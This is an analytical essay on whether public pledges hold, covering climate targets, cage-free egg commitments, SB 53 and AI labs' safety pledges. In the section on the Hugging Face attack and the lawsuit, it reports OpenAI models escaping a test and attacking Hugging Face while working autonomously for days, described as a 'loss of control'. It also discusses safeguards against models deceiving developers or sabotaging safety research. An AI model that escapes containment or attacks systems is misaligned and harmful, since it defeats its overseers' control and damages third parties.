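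SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), private citizens cannot sue a developer for failing to comply with the law, although an employee who suffers retaliation can sue. The law faced a political threat before it took effect. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) describes a federal order of December 2025 that discouraged states from regulating AI. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

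*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that California was still putting the act into practice in November 2026. By then New York and Illinois had passed similar laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### A lawsuit over public assurances

California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how a public assurance can help a state build a case under older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it on 16 November 2026 under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public it kept its experimental testing under strict control and constant oversight, and that this was untrue in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated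 Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also said it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack and strengthened its safeguards.

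A state can demand documents, unlike a journalist, but it may not get them quickly. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, quotes the lawsuit's complaint that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. If the case goes ahead, a judge can decide what OpenAI has to hand over.

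### Why private promises seldom trigger these laws

A promise cannot mislead consumers who never heard about it, so the FTC has little basis for a case when a company breaks a private promise. If OpenAI had described its testing only in a confidential letter to a federal agency, California would have found it much harder to argue that the company had deceived the public.

Investors who sue over a false statement normally have to show that they relied on it. Since *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), they have been able to argue that a share price in an efficient market reflects the company's public statements, so anyone who bought at that price relied on them. That argument doesn't work for a promise known only to a few officials. Keeping quiet about the promise is not usually fraud either. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue under Rule 10b-5(b)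 over a company's silence unless it makes something else the company said misleading.

SB 53 requires a developer to follow its published framework, which does not include secret promises to a government. The law's ban on false statements also covers private ones, so a developer that lied privately about catastrophic risk could still be breaking the law, but the attorney general would have to find out about the lie before acting.

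If a private promise is part of a contract, the other party can still sue when it is broken. A company that knowingly lies to a federal agency about whether it kept its promise may be committing a crime, even if nobody else sees the lie. But a company that made the promise sincerely and later abandoned it without saying so has not necessarily lied to anyone.

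## Do public pledges stick in other industries?

To find out whether publicity makes a promise last, a researcher would need similar companies to make the same promise, some in public and some in private. Suppose 200 similar factories promise to halve their water use within five years. Half of them, chosen at random, publish the promise, and the rest tell only an inspector, who reads every factory's water meter at the end. If 70 of the 100 factories that published the promise keep it, and only 50 of the other 100 do, publicity probably caused the difference.

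Companies choose which promises to publish rather than having them picked at random, and they are likely to publish the ones they expect to keep. Suppose half the factories find it easy to save water and have a 90% chance of keeping a promise to do so, while the other half find it hard and have a 40% chance. If only the factories that find it easy publish their promises, 90% of the public promises will be kept and 40% of the private ones. Publicity will appear to have helped a lot even though it had no effect.

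Missing records distort the comparison in the opposite direction, because companies rarely reveal the private promises they broke. Nobody knows how large either distortion is, so researchers can't subtract them.

Researchers can usually only track public pledges until their deadlines, or compare companies that pledged with similar companies that didn't. Neither method isolates the effect of publicity. But if many public pledges fail unnoticed, publishing a pledge is not enough to make a company keep it.

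### What happened to the climate targets for 2020

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) tracks 1,041 companies that had set targets for cutting their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020 and reported them to CDP, a non-profit that collects climate commitments. Together, the companies directly emitted 2.5 billion tonnes in 2020, about 5% of the world's total. Their average target was a cut of about 24%.

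By the companies' own account, 633 of them (61%) met their targets and 88 (9%) failed. The targets of the other 320 (31%) disappeared.

Jiang and colleagues sorted the targets by each company's last report on them. A target was "achieved" if that report showed 100% progress or said the company had reached it. It was "failed" if the company was still reporting on it in 2021, when the results for 2020 came out, and had fallen short. It was "disappeared" if the company stopped reporting on it before 2021 without reaching it. Jiang and colleagues excluded companies that stopped reporting to CDP altogether, because something else had probably happened to the business.

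A company can drop a climate target and adopt more ambitious ones. In 2017 the airline Finnair said it would lower the intensity of its carbon emissions by about 17% from 2013 levels by 2020. In 2020 its financial statements did not mention the target, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability*. Finnair had set two more ambitious targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045, but readers of the statements could not tell whether it had met the old one.

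Most of the 320 companies whose targets disappeared would probably have missed them. Jiang and colleagues could check this for the 117 that had promised to cut their total emissions, rather than their emissions per unit of output or sales, and 63% of those emitted too much in 2020 to have met their target. The share of companies that kept their promise therefore depends heavily on what one assumes about the 320.

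| Assumption about the 320 companies | Companies that met their targets |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 633 of 721, or 88% |
| 63% of them missed | About 751 of 1,041, or 72% |
| All of them missed | 633 of 1,041, or 61% |

The middle figure is probably closest to the truth, although the 117 companies may not be typical of the rest. It may still slightly overstate success, because a company that achieved one target counts as a success even if another target disappeared, and because the pandemic may have helped some companies by cutting their output in 2020. The pandemic does not explain the disappearances, since only 15% of them happened that year.

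### Who noticed the failures?

Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that failed to meet their targets. Only 26 of these reports acknowledged the failure, and 16 of those did so in plain words such as "missed". Twelve companies issued press releases about meeting their targets, but no company issued one about missing or dropping a target.

The news media covered three of the 88 failures, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan Activewear. All three companies had already admitted failing in their own reports. Jiang and colleagues found no coverage of the targets that disappeared. They searched for keywords in headlines, so they could have missed articles that mentioned a failure further down, but they would have had to miss a great many for coverage to have been common.

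They then looked for penalties. Compared with companies that met their targets, those that failed had no statistically significant fall in their share prices, environmental ratings or tone of press coverage, and no significant rise in environmental proposals from shareholders. Announcing a target had improved companies' ratings and press coverage, though not their share prices, so a company could benefit from announcing a target and keep that benefit after missing it.

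With only 88 failures to study, Jiang and colleagues could have missed a small penalty. Kraft Heinz and FedEx suggest that companies can face one when people do find out. Around the time that headlines reported their failures, their share prices did about 5.8% and 4.2% worse than expected, and shareholders submitted environmental proposals at both companies the following year. Two cases prove little, since share prices move for many reasons. But if the headlines were the cause, investors penalized two companies that had been frank about their failures and not the dozens that hadn't.

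Campaigners could not easily use the study to fix this. Columbia News Service reports that the researchers' agreement with CDP forbids them to name the companies whose targets disappeared. CDP has also removed a search function that let the public see a small number of companies' responses. The pledges were public in that companies had disclosed them, but an outsider would have had to work hard to learn how they ended.

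Some of the results fit the idea that scrutiny helps. Companies whose emissions received more press coverage met their targets more often, and targets failed or disappeared less often in countries with a freer press. Those companies and countries differ in other ways, so the press may not be the cause. But targets disappeared more often in countries that require companies to disclose environmental information. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under pressure may prefer to drop a target than to miss it in public. If so, more scrutiny could lead companies to drop more pledges, while making the remaining ones look better.

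### Do companies cut emissions after making a pledge?

A company may miss its target and still pollute less than it would have without one. To test this, Bolton and Kacperczyk (2021), in an early draft of *Firm Commitments*, compared companies with and without climate commitments. Their data covered 17,385 listed companies from 2011 to 2019. Of these, 1,957 had declared a commitment to CDP, and 455 had signed up to the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks whether companies' targets are in line with climate science.

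Bolton and Kacperczyk compared each company that had pledged to cut emissions with a company of similar market value in the same industry that had not. In the year after the pledge, the companies that had pledged reduced their emissions more than their matches did. Over three years the difference was very weak and, if anything, slightly favoured the companies that had not pledged.

In the published version of *Firm Commitments*, Bolton and Kacperczyk still conclude that companies reduce their emissions after committing, but that the effect on total corporate emissions has been small. One reason is that the companies with the most to cut were the least likely to join. Within an industry, companies with lower emissions committed more often and made stronger promises. In Responsible Care, by contrast, members polluted more than non-members.

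Companies also tended to measure their progress from a year in which their emissions had been unusually high. Suppose a company emitted 100 tonnes in 2015, 120 in 2016 and 105 in 2017, and in 2018 it promises a 20% cut. It would have to get down to 84 tonnes if it measured the cut from 2017, but only to 96 if it measured from 2016. With the 2016 baseline, it would have made 15 of the required 24 tonnes of cuts before it promised anything. Bolton and Kacperczyk found this pattern among all companies, but it was stronger among those with high emissions, which had the most reason to fear missing a target.

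Even with this head start, many companies have fallen behind. *Decarbonization Commitments* (Kacperczyk, 2025) reports that over ten years, 72% of companies with pledges cut their direct emissions more slowly than their targets required. Over the most recent three years, the figure was 56%. Part of the ten-year period probably predates the pledges, and the emissions data date from 2021. A company behind schedule can also catch up, for example by replacing a coal boiler in the final year, so these figures show only that many companies are at risk of missing their targets.

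Companies are still making climate pledges. *Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026) reports that 84% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, disclosed a climate target in 2025. Many of the newer pledges are to reach net zero emissions by about 2050, so nobody will be able to judge for decades whether companies kept them. Among 1,972 large companies worldwide, the number with such a pledge rose from 70 in 2019 to 1,236 in 2024.

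Dietz and Hastreiter (2026), in *Corporate net zero targets*, looked for early effects by comparing changes in similar companies before and after some of them made a net zero pledge. They found little evidence of large or immediate emissions cuts. Most estimates pointed to gradual reductions but were too imprecise to rule out no effect. Some of the more demanding management practices improved, but often the improvement began before the company announced its pledge. In those cases, the pledge may have publicised a change already under way.

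Bauer, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate Green Pledges*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They used news articles to identify pledges by US companies and found that sizeable falls in emissions tended to follow, especially in the dirtiest industries. Share prices rose when companies announced the pledges. The companies that pledged were dirtier than others in their industries, whereas Bolton and Kacperczyk found that pledging companies were cleaner.

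The studies may disagree partly because they looked at different pledges. Every pledge in Bauer and colleagues' data had appeared in the news, while many of those reported to CDP probably had not. Companies may be more likely to keep a pledge that many people have heard of. But journalists may also leave out more of the pledges that mean very little, in which case the news coverage itself had no effect.

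Outside checks on the pledge itself could help too. *The anatomy of decarbonizing firms* (Coqueret, Giroux and Qiu, 2026) links science-based targets, which outsiders validate, to lower emissions. However, Dietz and Hastreiter's review of earlier studies reports strong evidence that the companies that choose these targets are unusual, and limited average effects in the short term.

### Cage-free eggs

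Food companies' pledges to use only cage-free eggs are simpler than emissions pledges. The company has no base year to choose, and it has broken its pledge if it still buys eggs from caged hens after the deadline. Companies made most of these pledges from 2015 onwards, usually after pressure from animal welfare groups, and 2025 was the most common deadline.

The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of 84 groups in 72 countries, tracks companies' cage-free egg pledges by name. Sarfas (2025), in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*, reports the Alliance's finding that companies had fulfilled 92% of the pledges due by the end of 2024. Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled* reports that 1,147 companies were covered.

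A later count was much less favorable. *Tactics In Practice* (Polanco, 2026), a report for the animal advocacy research group Faunalytics, found that companies had fulfilled 64% of the cage-free pledges due before 2026. They had fulfilled only 6% of the pledges that were due under the Better Chicken Commitment, a set of welfare standards for chickens raised for meat.

| Who counted | Pledges | Date of count | Fulfilled | Companies that reported nothing |
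|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Wing Alliance | Cage-free eggs, due by the end of 2024 | July 2025 | 92% | Apparently counted as unfulfilled |
| Faunalytics | Cage-free eggs, due before 2026 | 2 February 2026 | 64% | Counted as unfulfilled |
| Faunalytics | Better Chicken Commitment, due before 2026 | 2 February 2026 | 6% | Counted as unfulfilled |

The share of pledges fulfilled probably fell from 92% to 64% mainly because more than 1,000 further pledges came due in 2025. If both groups counted the same pledges, companies had fulfilled only about a third of the 2025 ones by early February. Some companies may have met the deadline in December and not yet announced it. But companies with earlier deadlines may also have found the change easiest, which would make the 92% a poor guide to how later pledges would turn out.

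Faunalytics counts a pledge as fulfilled once the company publicly announces that it has met the pledge. Nobody has to inspect the eggs, so a company could lie, but one that says nothing gets no credit. This is much stricter than excluding silent companies, which would have raised the success rate of the 2020 climate targets to 88%. It can be unfair to companies that comply without announcing it. In *Cage-free in the US*, a campaigner says the grocery chain Trader Joe's seemed to be making progress, judging by the signs in its shops, but had not reported any.

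Campaigners compiled or commissioned all these figures. Their motives are mixed, because a high rate suggests that their campaigns work and a low rate supports the case for more campaigning. The figures are easier to trust because the companies are named, so a company on the wrong list can object.

### What the campaigners do about broken pledges

Some food companies have also tried to erase their egg pledges. In August 2026, The Humane League's *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (2026) accused Land O'Lakes, Flowers Foods and HP Hood of removing their policies. It also listed companies that had fulfilled their pledges, including Hershey and Campbell's. In January, the Open Wing Alliance (2026) had named nine restaurant companies that had not reported meeting their 2025 deadlines, including Krispy Kreme and Shake Shack.

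Jiang and colleagues found no news coverage of 320 companies dropping their climate targets. But three food companies that removed their egg policies appeared in what campaigners call a "Hall of Shame", because somebody had kept a list of the egg pledges and went back to check it.

Campaigners also sometimes agree to take down their public criticism if the company starts reporting its progress, according to *Cage-free in the US*. Companies would have little reason to accept this deal if the criticism did not hurt them. Still, public criticism does not always work. The supermarket chain Kroger also missed its 2025 deadline, as Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare* reports.

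Companies switched to cage-free eggs partly because of state laws, not just pressure from campaigners. Several US states, including California and Massachusetts, ban the sale of eggs from caged hens, so companies that sell there had to change part of their supply anyway. According to Food Processing, about 46% of US laying hens were cage-free by August 2025, which also made the eggs easier to find.

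Companies have done much worse on the same promise in Asia. LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a press release about a protest in Bangkok, names ten international companies that promised to use only cage-free eggs worldwide by 2025. By early November 2026, none had confirmed doing so in Asia. The hotel group IHG reported that 99.2% of its US hotels met its commitment, compared with 0% in Greater China.

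Some of these companies have narrowed or delayed their promises instead of keeping them. The Open Wing Alliance praised Unilever in 2025, but the company now says it will end its commitment to reach 100% cage-free eggs worldwide. It reports having reached 100% in Europe and North America, but only 7% in Asia and Oceania as of 2023, its latest figure. Kraft Heinz's policy of September 2026 commits it to cage-free eggs only in North America and Europe. Sodexo has extended its deadline to as late as 2035 in some countries.

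A shortage of cage-free eggs in Asia explains some of this, and the campaigners acknowledge the difficulty. But Unilever and Kraft Heinz both describe Europe and North America as their biggest markets, so they may also expect to lose fewer customers by breaking the promise elsewhere. The pledge was equally public in every country, but countries differed in how hard it was to keep and how much anyone could do about a breach.

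### Does telling other people make someone follow through?

Psychologists can decide at random who makes a commitment in public, which researchers who study companies usually can't do. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard asked students to judge the lengths of lines while other people gave wrong answers. Some students first wrote down their own judgement, signed it and expected to hand it in. They were much less likely to go along with the wrong answers than students who had written nothing. But students who wrote their judgement on a sheet they expected to throw away also resisted better than those who wrote nothing, so a good part of the effect came from making a commitment, even a private one.

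An audience can even make people try less hard. *When Intentions Go Public* (Peter Gollwitzer and colleagues, 2009) reports four small experiments, several with law students. Students who strongly wanted to become lawyers spent less time working on legal cases if the experimenter had taken notice of their stated intention to study hard. The researchers suggest that this recognition made the students feel closer to being lawyers already, so they had less need to work for it.

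These experiments are weak evidence about companies that win praise for a climate target and then drop it, because they concern people's wish to be consistent or to feel that they are becoming who they want to be. In a company, the chief executive who makes a promise may retire before the deadline, and the purchasing manager who has to find the eggs may never have said anything in public. The students also didn't have to consider anything like a supplier's price or a competitor's costs, and the experiments lasted minutes or days rather than ten years.

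Companies also face audience costs, which neither experiment tested.

### What the lasting pledges had in common

The egg pledges that companies kept had a deadline, a measurable act, a tracker that named the companies, and serious consequences for failure. A deadline prevents a company from claiming indefinitely that it is still making progress. A measurable act makes it hard to argue about whether the company has done what it said. The tracker shows when a company drops its pledge, and campaigners can then impose the consequences.

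| | Cage-free eggs | Better Chicken Commitment | Climate targets for 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Yes, most often 2025 | Yes, most often 2026 | Yes |
| Measurable act | Yes | Yes | Yes, but companies chose the base year |
| Tracker that names companies | Yes | Yes | No public list of the targets that disappeared |
| Response to failure | Campaigns, and laws in some places | Campaigns | No measurable penalty in most cases |
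| Share kept | 64% of those due | 6% of those due | Between 61% and 88% |

The success rates in the table cannot show that these features caused companies to keep their pledges. Companies met their climate targets about as often as their egg pledges, even though the climate targets had no comparable tracker and companies had little fear of being punished for missing them. But companies usually meet easy targets whether or not anyone is watching, and they chose their climate targets themselves, often measuring progress from a convenient base year. Saving energy can also pay for itself.

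The Better Chicken Commitment is a better test of how much the four features can achieve, because it involves many of the same campaigners and similar public pledges. Most of its deadlines fall in 2026, so the early figure of 6% may improve. But the standards require slower-growing birds and more space, which make every chicken more expensive to raise, and few laws require competitors to bear the same cost. If a promise is expensive enough to keep, a company can still be better off breaking it, even when a tracker and a campaign make the breach public.

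## Have AI developers kept their public safety pledges?

AI developers have been making public safety pledges since 2023, long enough for outsiders to check some of them. A developer can keep a pledge, break it, openly rewrite it or let it lapse. For example, a developer that has promised a safety report with every new model breaks the pledge if it releases a model without one. It rewrites the pledge openly if it announces that it will now report only on its largest models. It lets the pledge lapse if the reports become rarer and nobody at the company mentions the promise again. Users lose the same information in all three cases, but after an open rewrite they can at least know that they have lost it.

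### The White House commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies followed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, for example, to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to protect their model weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

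In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. One was whether the company has a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. They looked for answers in what each of the 16 companies had itself published by the end of 2024, and gave a 1 if they found enough evidence that the company had done what it promised and a 0 otherwise. Two of them scored all 480 answers separately and disagreed on about a quarter, largely because the commitments were vague. The whole team then settled those scores.

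The average score was 52%. OpenAI came top with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers that publishes guidance on carrying out such commitments. The guidance may have helped, or these companies may have been more willing to publish what they do.

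The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17% (8 of the 48 available points). Eleven companies scored zero, and none earned all three points.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, which does not prove that the company broke its promise. The companies had mostly not promised to publish such evidence, and a company may reasonably avoid describing its defences to thieves. If 12 of the 16 companies had guarded their weights well but only five had written about it, the study would still have recorded 11 zeros.

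Sharing information with governments is even harder to see from outside. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got this point, because they had announced agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, access to their models. A company that regularly briefed officials in private would have scored zero.

A score of 1 can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for a constructive step even if they did something else that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies that made no audio or image models automatically got the points for labelling AI-generated audio and images.

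The scores also can't show whether the pledges changed anything. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they had to do that to sell the models. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show what they did differently because of it.

The researchers scored companies using only the companies' own publications, so leaks and news stories could not lower a score. OpenAI therefore got the point for advancing safety research even though journalists had reported in 2024 that it had left its best-known safety team short of computing power.

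### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over the next four years.

Ten months later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited six people familiar with the team's work who said it had never received close to 20%. Managers had routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. By then the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had both resigned, and OpenAI had disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* later reported that the team had received about 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

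However, the pledge gave OpenAI a lot of leeway. One of Kahn's sources said that the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20% or when it would provide it. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023, it owed this research 20 units by July 2027. It could keep its word by providing five units a year, or by providing one a year for three years and 17 in the last. If its total had grown to 1,000 units by July 2027, the 20 units would be only 2% of that, probably much less than many people expected when they heard "20%".

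In a letter published in July 2024, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the promise and, if not, what share of its computing power it was giving to safety research (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold the promise, NDTV reports. It also said the promise had always covered safety work across the company, rather than one team.

The original announcement partly supports OpenAI's later reading, since OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But it had promised the computing power for "superintelligence alignment", which is much narrower than safety. Work to stop a present-day chatbot from giving dangerous advice would count under the later reading but probably not under the original text.

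OpenAI seems to have broken the promise as the team understood it, but perhaps not as written, because the four years do not end until July 2027. Even then, outsiders will not be able to tell whether it kept the promise unless OpenAI publishes how it divided its computing power.

Journalists and senators could ask about the pledge because its text was public, but only insiders knew whether OpenAI had kept it, and they had strong reasons to keep quiet. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements that let it take back their shares if they criticised it. After journalists exposed the agreements, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed by them and that the company was changing its paperwork.

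OpenAI lost some trust over the episode and may have lost staff because of it. At least six other safety researchers had left in the preceding months, and one, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had lost trust in the company's leaders. But the departures may have had other causes. Sutskever, for example, had taken part in a failed attempt to remove Altman.

### Who published a safety framework on time?

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Anyone could check whether a company had published its framework on time, which makes this one of the clearest pledges in the industry. California later made frameworks of this kind compulsory for large developers.

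Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed, so this part of the pledge required little of them. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the days before the Paris summit, which suggests the deadline had some effect. xAI published a draft and said it would publish a final version within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that xAI missed that date. The final version came out in August 2025.

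The less prominent signers did worse. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, counted 12 companies with frameworks in early 2026. Even if all 12 signed the Seoul commitments, at least eight of the 20 signers still had no framework a year after the deadline. Their failure was as easy to discover as xAI's but attracted much less attention.

A company could also meet the deadline with a weak document, since it chose its own danger thresholds. Publishing a framework on time is little evidence of whether a company will follow it when doing so is expensive.

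### Google's late safety report

The Seoul signers also promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it, and to explain any part that governments or other outside bodies played in the assessment. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. Fortune (2025) reported in April that critics saw this as a violation of Google's commitments.

A Google manager had told TechCrunch that the release was only "experimental" and that the company would publish a report when the model was ready for full release. TIME points out that Google had by then offered the model to all of its free users. The distinction can't have mattered much to the hundreds of millions of people who could use it.

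Google published a short report 22 days after the release. On 28 April it added a 17-page document that mentioned outside testers but did not name them. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, records in its timeline *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that Google did not answer journalists who asked whether the British government's AI Security Institute had tested the model.

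In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter to Google that called its conduct "a troubling breach of trust" (PauseAI, 2025). Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone rigorous checks (Nolan, 2025). It also told TIME that the testers included the institute and three named companies. But Google gave the institute the model only after releasing it to the public.

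Google's conduct is open to criticism, but it was not clearly a breach. The Seoul commitments required outside evaluations only "as appropriate" and set no deadline for explaining them. PauseAI itself accuses Google of violating only the spirit of the promise to assess risks before deployment, since Google said it had tested the model internally. The case for a breach is stronger on the promise to explain the role of governments. Google explained it five months late and under pressure, so the explanation could not help anyone deciding in April whether to trust the model.

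Because Google's commitment was public and in writing, campaigners could press the company on a specific question, which it eventually answered. The campaign may not have changed Google's usual practice, however. Google DeepMind gave the institute early access to models both before and after this dispute, so Gemini 2.5 Pro may have been an exception.

Other companies had similar gaps in their safety reporting. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the tool's safety report 22 days later, according to TIME. Nolan reports that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, which it described as "not a frontier model" because some of its other models were more capable. The White House commitments of July 2023 similarly covered only models more powerful than any then available.

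### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its protections kept the risks at an acceptable level. Under the policy, Anthropic would have to pause if its models became dangerous faster than it could put protections in place.

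Anthropic has kept an important part of this policy. It had promised stricter protections for models that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons, including filters that block dangerous requests and answers. It turned these protections on in May 2025 and has worked to improve them since. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to develop the filters and says the burden they imposed was reasonable.

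On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without the promise to pause. It mainly argued that a pause by one company would let less careful competitors take the lead. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic had also found it hard to tell when a model was dangerous enough to require the next level of protection. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high, and by the time anyone had finished a longer study, more powerful models were available. Some of the strictest security measures might also be impossible for any company without government help.

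Williams and Freund describe another problem that Anthropic gave as a reason. Once it declared that a model had crossed a threshold, it would have to adopt very expensive protections or even pause, so it had an incentive not to declare this. A pledge of this kind can therefore make a company less honest about what its models can do, just as a fine for reporting accidents would discourage people from reporting them.

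The pledge was always weaker than it looked. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic later broadened the exception to include any competitor about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. This exception was in a footnote. Many people thought the pledge was binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them.

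Anthropic replaced the pause with a promise to report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models and its reasons for continuing. It also publishes a list of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. But Anthropic largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and the new policy requires outsiders to review its risk reports only in certain circumstances.

Williams and Freund were unhappy with the change at first but later viewed it more positively, because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused and preferred that it admit this. They still worry that other companies will copy the retreat but not the new reports. Their argument for honesty is good, but the public is still less protected than it thought it was. A pause would also have been a more believable warning because it is costly, whereas a company can publish an alarming report and release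 the model anyway.

Anthropic rewrote this pledge openly, explained the change, and has since published three more versions with the alterations marked. It did not clearly break the pledge, because it had not announced that any model required a pause. But it had also signed the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. A company can't remove that promise by editing its own policy, although it can still choose how to set the thresholds.

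Anthropic itself announced its retreat from its pledge to pause, so detection was certain and more publicity could not have held it to the promise. It evidently expected to lose less from public disappointment than it might one day lose by pausing. Retreating early probably also reduced the damage to its reputation, since releasing a dangerous model while the pledge was still in force would have looked much worse.

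### The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, sorts dangerous abilities into levels, including "High" and "Critical". In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and for the first time treated a model as High in cybersecurity. According to the model's safety report, *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, OpenAI did so without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. This cautious decision activated some of the framework's safeguards.

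OpenAI's framework also required protections against a High model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their safety research (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had left these out, because it found no sign of them. If the group was right, OpenAI may have broken SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

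OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It argued that the extra protections were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it called long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI safety group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

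OpenAI's explanation has two weaknesses. First, the company published the narrower reading along with the model, so outsiders could not have known in advance that the promise meant this. Second, it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts. It lacked conclusive evidence on either ability, but it assumed only that the model might be dangerous at hacking, not that it might be able to work alone for long periods, and so avoided having to add the extra protections.

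That doesn't prove a violation, because OpenAI may have always intended this reading and a court might accept it. The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. But the dispute shows how a company can narrow a pledge without breaking it or announcing a change. If OpenAI had called its reading a material change to the framework, SB 53 would have required it to publish the revised framework and its reasons for the change.

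### After the Hugging Face attack

The dispute became more serious in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, reportedly working alone for days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, argued that the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The attack makes it much harder for OpenAI to use its February defence for these models. But they are newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the attack doesn't show whether OpenAI was right in February.

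The attack also raised the question of whether OpenAI had to stop work. The company had promised in its framework to "halt further development" of a model that reached the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Several experts told Nolan that the models seemed to have reached this level (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026).

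Johnston thought the models were Critical on a plain reading of the definition, but acknowledged that this could be disputed. Another part of the definition refers to finding previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws the models used may not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about whether the models were Critical. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

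In August, Fortune reported that OpenAI said it had paused AI training for two weeks after the attack and introduced new security measures. No rule was known to have forced a pause that long, though it may have been what the framework required. If a company never says whether a model is Critical, outsiders cannot tell whether it kept its promise or chose a shorter pause than the framework required.

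When California sued OpenAI in November, the attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The lawsuit relies on laws older than SB 53, so it leaves open whether OpenAI violated SB 53 in February.

### Did publicity prevent retreats or only reveal them?

The table compares the main pledges.

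| Pledge | Outcome | How outsiders found out | Known cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 20% of its computing power for alignment | Disputed, and not due in full until July 2027 | Anonymous staff | Lost trust, questions from senators |
| Seoul: publish a safety framework by February 2025 | At least eight of 20 signers had none a year later | Anyone could look | Little for the less prominent signers |
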